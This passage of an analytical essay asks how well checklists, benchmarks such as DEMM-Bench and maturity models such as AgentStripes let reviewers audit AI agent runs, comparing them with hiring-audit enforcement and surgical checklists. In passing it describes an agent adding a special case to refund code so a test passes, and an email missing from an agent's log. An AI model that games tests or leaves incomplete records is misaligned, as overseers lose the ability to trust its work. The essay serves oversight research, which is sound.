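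Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the 17 concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, data and methods, and public posting. Both work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and so has an interest in how strictly the city enforces the law. DCI also produced a fifth of the reports Gerchick and colleagues studied.

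Both reviews covered the same companies' published audits, so a difference in evidence probably does not explain why their counts differ. However, Gerchick and colleagues found that employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so two reviewers who visited a page months apart could have read different documents.

According to DLA Piper, the state's auditors blamed procedure, finding that the department had not used its formal "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when deciding whether there was a violation. The workbook would have given staff a set procedure, and the office technical expertise. Because the department used neither, the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

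New York is therefore a poor example for critics of checklists, because the reviewers who found almost nothing had skipped their own procedure. If the workbook would have led them to even half of the 17, the case supports using checklists properly rather than abandoning them.

The state counted potential violations, and one company could account for several, so 17 out of 32 is not a failure rate. The state auditors were looking for weaknesses in a city department, so they may also have listed doubtful cases that the department had reasonably passed. Timko and Schmidt report that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to investigate all of the potential violations fully. Without a ruling on each one, nobody can calculate the department's detection rate or the state's false alarm rate.

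Both reviews also started with companies that had published an audit, so their sample left out employers that should have published one but did not. Complaints might have identified some of those employers, but when the state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The sources disagree about whether the department could investigate on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving it no such power, but Timko and Schmidt report the state's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. If the state is right, the low number of violations partly reflects how rarely the department looked for them.

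The department agreed to adopt 10 of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the technology office, check that audits are up to date, and look beyond the published summaries by using interviews, demonstrations of the tools and system documentation. It rejected a recommendation to create processes for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

The department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division. In November 2026 WilmerHale advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The department's greater capacity should help it find more violations, but how many it finds will still depend on whether it looks beyond employers that publish audits.

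### One surgical checklist, different results

Hospitals have much better data on what checklists achieve. In 2009, a study supported by the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item surgical checklist at eight hospitals around the world. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* summarises the result as a statistically significant fall in deaths and complications. The UK and Canada later made such checklists mandatory.

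But a 2014 study of the checklist's introduction across Ontario found no significant reduction in either. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* compares several studies, including a multicentre study by a Boston group, apparently the 2009 one. The table also includes results from *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, which covers a hospital in Chile, and from a systematic review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*.

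| Setting | Reported change in deaths |
|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, 2009 | 47% lower |
| Ontario, 2014 | 8.5% lower, not significant |
| Scotland, all acute hospitals | 36.6% lower |
| Australia, over five years | 23.3% lower |
| One hospital in Chile | Almost 30% lower odds of death |
| Cardiac surgery at one teaching hospital | 62% lower |

Several of these studies compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the checklist, so other improvements in care may explain part of the change. In Scotland, patients who did not have surgery showed no similar trend, which makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation. But the Scottish hospitals introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and the programme's other parts may have helped.

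One possible explanation for the Ontario result is that staff did not always carry out the checklist's steps. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists there. They found that teams reviewed the checklist inconsistently and often recorded it as complete when it was not. The interviews cannot show how common these lapses were across the province or how many deaths they caused.

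Ontario's hospitals may also have had less room to improve. The Chilean researchers suggest that the checklist may expose hospitals whose care is not yet of a high standard, so its effect would be largest where care was weakest. A third explanation is that hospitals introduced the checklist badly. According to *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, the organisers of a voluntary statewide programme in South Carolina concluded that surgical teams must change their behaviour to use the checklist effectively. They therefore built a twelve-part programme around it.

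Whatever caused the Ontario result, the interviews matter for the review of records because someone who had only the completed forms could have found that every team followed the procedure. The forms, like a harness's log, come from the party under review, so the reviewer would also need an independent account, such as an observer's notes from the operating theatre. The Colorado researchers observed operations and found that compliance was suboptimal and differed between surgical specialties.

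### How far these cases apply to a single run

A surgical checklist works by prompting people to act before or during the operation, so the mortality figures do not measure how well auditors find faults. If a nurse notices that an antibiotic is missing, the team can still give it, but an auditor who finds the same gap a month later can only report it. A checklist could therefore save many lives in hospitals and still be a poor way to review finished runs, or the reverse. In both settings, a tick is weak evidence when the person who made it had a reason to tick every box or did so out of habit.

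Hiring audits also differ from run reviews in that they examine averages over many candidates. A ratio of 1 or 0.7 does not show whether the tool treated a particular woman fairly. To review her case, someone would need her application, the tool's output, the cut-off used that day and a record of what the recruiter did with the result.

*Pramana* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to attach evidence to their claims, notes that auditing an opaque hiring tool means reconstructing each candidate's score from logs. If those logs are missing, even the yearly averages become unreliable. But logs that are sufficient for calculating the averages may still omit what the recruiter did.

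*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) goes further by proposing to audit each decision, examining whether it would have changed if the candidate had been different. The method flags a decision when the measured bias exceeds a threshold. A low threshold sends human reviewers many sound decisions, while a high one misses harm. A threshold that suited one set of data also worked poorly on another, so a firm could not simply add the published threshold to its checklist.

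New York's experience is still relevant to run review because in both cases a reader compares documents with stated requirements. It shows that such readers can overlook faults visible on the page, and that a document can meet a requirement while giving the reader very little information. It cannot show how often either would happen with agent logs.

### Which questions suit a checklist

An item suits a checklist if somebody can write down, before seeing the run, which record to check and what counts as a pass. This is close to Zhao's definition of an auditable claim. The questions below come from the email and refund examples.

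| Question about the run | Does a checklist suit it? |
|---|---|
| Does each tool call in the log include its arguments? | Yes, a script can check the field |
| Did the server issue a grant for this recipient and attachment before delivery? | Yes, if the server's log is complete for that period |
| Does the log contain every email the agent sent? | Yes, but only by comparison with the gateway's log |
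| Does the refund repair work for amounts other than the one in the test? | Only partly, since someone has to choose what else to try |
| Did the approver understand what she was approving? | No, though a very short interval between approvals is a warning sign |
| Would the recipient be able to identify the customer? | No, it depends on what the recipient already knew |

The first three questions are worth asking every time, so auditors should not have to remember them. In Zhao's email example, even an inexperienced auditor with a checklist item that reads "compare the number of deliveries at the gateway with the number in the agent's log" would find the unrecorded fourth email, while an expert without the list might forget to check.

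A checklist can also prompt judgement. For the refund question, an item could tell the reviewer to run any repaired code with three new inputs of their choice. Two reviewers could complete this item and reach different conclusions. One who tried a refund of 130 dollars would catch the special case that the agent had added, but one who tried 80, 90 and 100 dollars would see three correct results and pass the code.

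A run checklist also needs an "undecidable" box, with space to name the missing record and who might hold it. A form with only yes and no boxes would push the reviewer in the case of Zhao's lost server log into a finding the evidence cannot support.

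## Do maturity levels show whether a run can be reviewed?

A customer choosing between two email agents has no disputed run to review yet, so she might compare their maturity levels and assume that the agent with the higher level will leave better evidence if something goes wrong. That assumption is reasonable only if different assessors would give an agent the same level and reviewers reach sounder findings on runs from agents with higher levels.

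### Checking only that a record exists

Many scales give credit for having an audit log, which invites the container fallacy that Solozobov warns about, where the existence of a record is treated as sufficient evidence. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) measured how often simple checks produce this error.

He built 64 cases from eight kinds of record, including workflow graphs, signed delegation tokens, logs from firewalls that screen tool calls, and ledgers that cover a system's whole life cycle. In each case, a method has to determine whether the record is enough to answer a question about one decision. The questions concern the eight properties in his maturity model, such as who acted, on whose authority and under which policy. Each kind of record appears once complete and seven times with something missing or contradictory.

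Three of the methods check only whether something exists: a trace linked to the decision, a record in a valid format (a schema), or a ledger entry. For each condition, the table shows how many of the eight cases these methods wrongly accepted as sufficient.

| Condition of the record | Trace check | Schema check | Ledger check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delegation or approval missing | 8 | 8 | 8 |
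| Policy missing | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Entries disagree about who acted or approved | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Model version and similar context missing | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Only the final action kept | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Links between events missing | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Only documents written afterwards kept | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The overclaim rate is the share of all judged cases that a method wrongly accepts. The trace check accepted 56 cases, of which only the eight complete ones were sufficient, so its rate is 48/64, or 75%. The schema check also scored 75%, and the ledger check scored 32/64, or 50%. A method that accepted every case would score 56/64, or 87.5%, so the trace check did only slightly better than accepting everything.

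Suppose the email agent's complete record of an email contains the tool call, the policy and the user's grant, and someone then deletes the grant. The trace check still finds a tool call linked to the email and accepts the record. But a reviewer can no longer tell from the record who authorised the email, so the case counts as an overclaim.

Solozobov also tested software that judges each of the eight properties separately and accepts a case only if every property the question needs is sufficient. It never overclaimed, but only 288 of its 512 judgements about individual properties (56.25%) were right. His main scoring rule reduces each judgement to "sufficient" or "insufficient", so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. On the question of who acted, the software was right in 48 of 64 cases, the same as if it had always answered "sufficient".

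The software can therefore correctly reject a record but give the wrong reason. If it reports a missing policy when the approval is missing, the reviewer may ask the firm for the wrong document.

Two much simpler methods also never overclaimed and accepted the same eight cases. One requires four documents: a description of the model or system, an audit trail, a graph of where the data came from, and a compliance package. The other applies the validity rules for each kind of record. So the results are a good reason to distrust a check for a single log, but they don't show that judging each property separately gives better overall verdicts than a demanding checklist.

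Every number in the table is 0 or 8 because Solozobov used fixed rules, without human judgement, to derive the correct answer from each scenario and its type of damage. The 64 cases therefore contain little more information than eight would. Two rounds of labelling agreed perfectly, but both applied the same rules.

The 75% also depends on the mix of cases. If half the cases had been complete and the rest divided equally among the seven kinds of damage, the trace check's rate would have been about 43%, even though the check would be no better. So the benchmark cannot show how often logs from real agents would mislead someone who only confirmed that they exist. It also does not test the five levels of his maturity model; he leaves that for later work.

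### How AgentStripes combines quality and evidence

In AgentStripes, the maturity model by Naik and colleagues, assessors rate one released version of an agent from 0 to 3 on each of 40 capabilities. A capability rated r scores (r / 3) × e, where e is the credit for the evidence behind the rating. This credit is 0.50 for documentation, 0.70 for most code, 0.85 for the developer's own runs, and 1.00 for tests by the assessor or an independent party.

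An approval step that the documentation describes as strong therefore scores (3/3) × 0.50 = 0.50. One that is adequate and visible in the code scores (2/3) × 0.70, or about 0.47. So a good description can score slightly higher than a working but less impressive control. Naik and colleagues acknowledge this, and publish the ratings and the evidence separately as well as the combined score.

The score is a weighted average of these credits on a scale from 0 to 100, and every 12.5 points earns one stripe, up to seven. Three gates can then hold the agent at a lower level:

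- An agent gets no stripes if it fails one of the basics, such as having instructions that let someone else run it.
- It gets at most one stripe if an important safeguard is weak, for example if a run can continue without any limit.
- It gets at most two stripes until its safety behaviours have appeared in actual runs. The last stripe requires tests by someone independent of both the developer and the assessor.

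The third gate requires fairly demanding evidence. To show that an agent controls consequential actions, for example, the tests must reach every tool that can take such an action, and some must include instructions planted by an attacker. The agent must pass every test at least five times and never act outside the approval or limit its developer claims.

These gates make the higher levels much more informative about safety than a policy document would be, but the levels are less informative about records. The capability that matters most to a reviewer is "Runs traceable", which means that someone can identify each run and inspect its model and tool calls afterwards. It has a medium weight, and no gate depends on it. Under the published weights, an agent with top marks for everything else and zero for traceability would score more than 95 and could earn all seven stripes. A customer who cares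 about reviewing runs should therefore ask for the traceability rating as well as the level.

She should also ask how the firm has configured the agent, because the level describes the version the developer shipped. Three of the software frameworks that Naik and colleagues assessed failed the safety gate only because a safeguard was off by default. In LangGraph, a framework for building agents, that safeguard was the approval step. A firm that switches the step on has a better control than the level suggests, and another firm could switch off a control that helped an agent earn its level.

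A level also stops applying when the next version is released. Someone reviewing a run from March needs the level of the version that ran in March, and they can identify that version only if the record includes its number.

### Changing the judges and changing the files

Naik and colleagues applied the model to 30 public repositories of Python agents, without running the agents. Three AI judges, almost always Claude Sonnet 5.5, read a selection of each agent's files, up to 90,000 characters in total. Seventeen agents got one stripe. One got two stripes, the most an agent can get without evidence from runs.

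The model could not assign a level to the other 12 because the judges had not seen the necessary files. The judges saw a median of 11 files, while the median agent's folder contained more than 130. In one case, the judges could see time limits on individual commands but not the agent's main loop, so they could not tell whether a run would ever stop. In three cases, the missing material was in an introductory file, past the 6,000-character point where the software cut it off.

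To find out how stable the levels were, the researchers compared the results of different panels of judges.

| What changed between the two assessments | Same level |
|---|---|
| The judges, and the second panel could not open any other files | 27 of 30 |
| The judges only | 8 of 8 |
| The judges and, for most agents, the files they saw | 11 of 22 |

Cohen's kappa was 0.79 for the first comparison and 0.09 for the third. With different files, the two panels agreed on the level hardly more often than they would by chance.

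The third comparison changed the judges as well as the files, so the choice of files may not account for all of this difference. A smaller test separates the two causes better. For nine agents, the researchers changed the selection to put files whose names suggested a safeguard first. A new panel then gave different results for 23 of 54 safety ratings. When a new panel read the original selection, only 6 of 54 differed. The choice of files seems to have mattered much more than the choice of judges, although none of the nine agents' levels changed.

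When both panels gave a rating, the two matched exactly 91% of the time with the same files and 84% of the time when the files could differ. Only one panel thought it had seen enough to give a rating in about 7% of cases with the same files and 13% when the files could differ. Under the gates, one missing rating can leave the whole level undecided.

This is good evidence that missing material can change an assessment even when the readers are consistent. But the material was in the repositories, and the judges missed it only because software chose which files they saw. As in Xia and colleagues' study of blank steps, better selection would help more than better logging. Naik and colleagues suggest including the files that matter for each gate, or letting judges request them. To request files, judges would need to know what to ask for, which is part of a reviewer's skill.

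The high agreement also does not show that the judges were right. They came from one model family and could make the same mistakes, and no person rated the agents for comparison. Software confirmed that 99% of the first panel's quotations appeared in the cited files, but nobody checked whether the quotations supported the ratings.

The judges disagreed on some capabilities even when they had identical files. On whether an agent reports its failures, their agreement was only 0.22 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. More files would probably not have helped, because the published rule did not clearly separate writing an error to a developer's log from telling the user what had failed. The proposed revision requires the agent to tell the user or the program that called it, which should make the judges' answers more consistent.

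The levels also depend on the rules for converting ratings into levels. If the safety gate had accepted ratings one point lower, 13 of the 30 levels would have changed. Naik and colleagues chose the thresholds by their own judgement and revised some rules after seeing results for these agents, so the model should next be tested on agents that weren't used to develop it.

### Treating missing evidence as a missing control

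When the judges cannot check a gate, AgentStripes reports a range, such as "zero to one stripe", with the lower end as the main result. Missing evidence never helps an agent pass a gate, and readers can still see that the judges did not find the control to be weak. The score is less strict because it normally leaves out capabilities that the judges could not assess. A developer could therefore raise an agent's score, and perhaps its level, by hiding a weak control that no gate depends on.

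Telukunta and colleagues instead counted anything undisclosed as absent, and 28 of their 35 deployments had the same profile of 0.25 for each of three layers and 0 for monitoring how agents interact. Their formula gives each of these 28 an overall score of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1875 = 0.075.

If one of these companies published evidence of basic interaction monitoring, its score for the fourth layer would rise to 0.25. Its overall score would also rise to 0.25, which is enough for the next level. The company might have had the monitoring for years, so it could rise a level just by publishing a document, without changing the records its agents keep.

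Telukunta and colleagues argue that the zeros probably reflect a real gap. Of the 22 products for operating agents they examined, none fully covered this kind of monitoring and only three covered it partly. That makes widespread use less likely, although companies can build their own tools. Treating the zero as a finding about a particular company would still be a mistake.

### Do higher levels go with better outcomes?

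Most of the figures linking maturity levels to better results, including those that Acharya reports, come from simulations. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* uses a six-month simulation of three invented healthcare organisations because there was no data from real groups of agents under its model. The paper warns against reading the results as a long-term forecast.

Another model shows why such a simulation cannot validate its levels. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026) describes a scale on which companies add more groups of security controls as they move up. The scores depend on how many of these controls are in place, so they improve with each level "by construction". Under different assumptions, the overall score ranged from 1.11 to 1.88 at level 1 and from 4.07 to 4.66 at level 5, but no combination of assumptions could make a higher level score worse than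 a lower one. Such a simulation can help a company understand how the scale works, but it can't show whether real companies at level 5 have fewer incidents, because the scores would be the same whether or not they did.

Expert opinion is somewhat better evidence, since experts can disagree with the model. Naik and colleagues describe CLEAR, a framework that combines measures of an agent's cost, speed, effectiveness, assurance and reliability. Fifteen people who lead deployments in companies rated how ready agents were for use. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with CLEAR's overall score and 0.41 with accuracy alone. This suggests that the combined score reflects something practitioners care about, but they rated readiness, so the result doesn't show which agents later caused trouble.

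Survey results depend heavily on definitions. Solozobov collects published figures on agents' readiness for production and finds that they range from 2% to 57.3%, depending on what counts as production. Results could vary in the same way when companies report their own maturity. Companies with poor records may also be less aware of their failures.

Telukunta and colleagues classified 62 documented incidents by the layers of control involved and found that 51 involved more than one layer. This supports their view that strength in one layer may not make up for weakness in another. But they did not assign maturity levels to the organisations involved or compare them with similar organisations that had no incident, so the study cannot show whether organisations at higher levels have fewer incidents.

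Naik and colleagues write of their own work that, until someone completes a validation study, "any statement that more stripes mean fewer failures would be unsupported".

Maturity levels need to be compared with an independent judgement, because a score can look convincing until someone makes that comparison. Solozobov cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which software maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by AI. The share they would have merged was about 24 percentage points below the score from automated tests. The tests measured something useful, but they overstated how much of the work the maintainers would accept.

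The older research on CMMI, the maturity model for software organisations, could help answer the more general question of whether levels can predict anything once customers start to rely on them. But even a strong link between CMMI levels and fewer software defects would not show that an agent's run can be reviewed. An organisation can deliver good software on time and still run an agent whose log omits the arguments of every tool call. CMMI also rates an organisation's processes, while the record of a run depends on the particular agent, its version and its settings.

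### What a validation would need

A useful study would fix each agent's maturity level before anyone saw results. Researchers who had not set the levels would then give the agents the same tasks, plant faults in some of the runs, and keep a complete record as the answer key. Reviewers would get only the records that each agent normally leaves, but could request other existing records. They should not know the agent's level or which runs contain a fault.

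Like the trial that Zhao suggests, the study would count faults found, false alarms and correct answers of "undecidable". The last count is essential because reviewers might make few wrong findings about an agent with poor records if they could not decide anything. The same reviewers should examine runs from agents at all levels. Otherwise, a firm with a high level might do well because it employs better reviewers.

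Naik and colleagues propose a study with several of these features. At least two human experts would assess each agent without seeing the AI judges' ratings, and the judges would come from at least two providers. People who did not know the agents' maturity levels would measure how often the agents fail when tools or networks break, and how often they violate rules under attack. These outcomes do not show whether a run can be reviewed, because an agent that seldom fails may still leave a record from which nobody can explain the failures that do occur.

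The study would also need many agents, because runs by the same agent often share the same gap. If a harness never records the arguments of tool calls, all of its runs will lack them. Twenty agents with 50 runs each would give 1,000 reviews, but for this purpose they would be closer to 20 independent observations than to 1,000. Naik and colleagues regard a correlation of 0.3 between score and failures as the smallest worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that weak at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need roughly 85 agents, nearly three times as many as they have assessed.

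The researchers should also test a much quicker alternative. Before the main reviews, someone could take one ordinary run from each agent and check whether its record shows the arguments of every tool call and who approved what, and whether an outside record exists. If the answers predicted the reviewers' success as well as the maturity level did, the level would add little for this purpose. The customer choosing an email agent can already try this by asking each supplier for the complete record of one run and trying to work out from it who approved the email.
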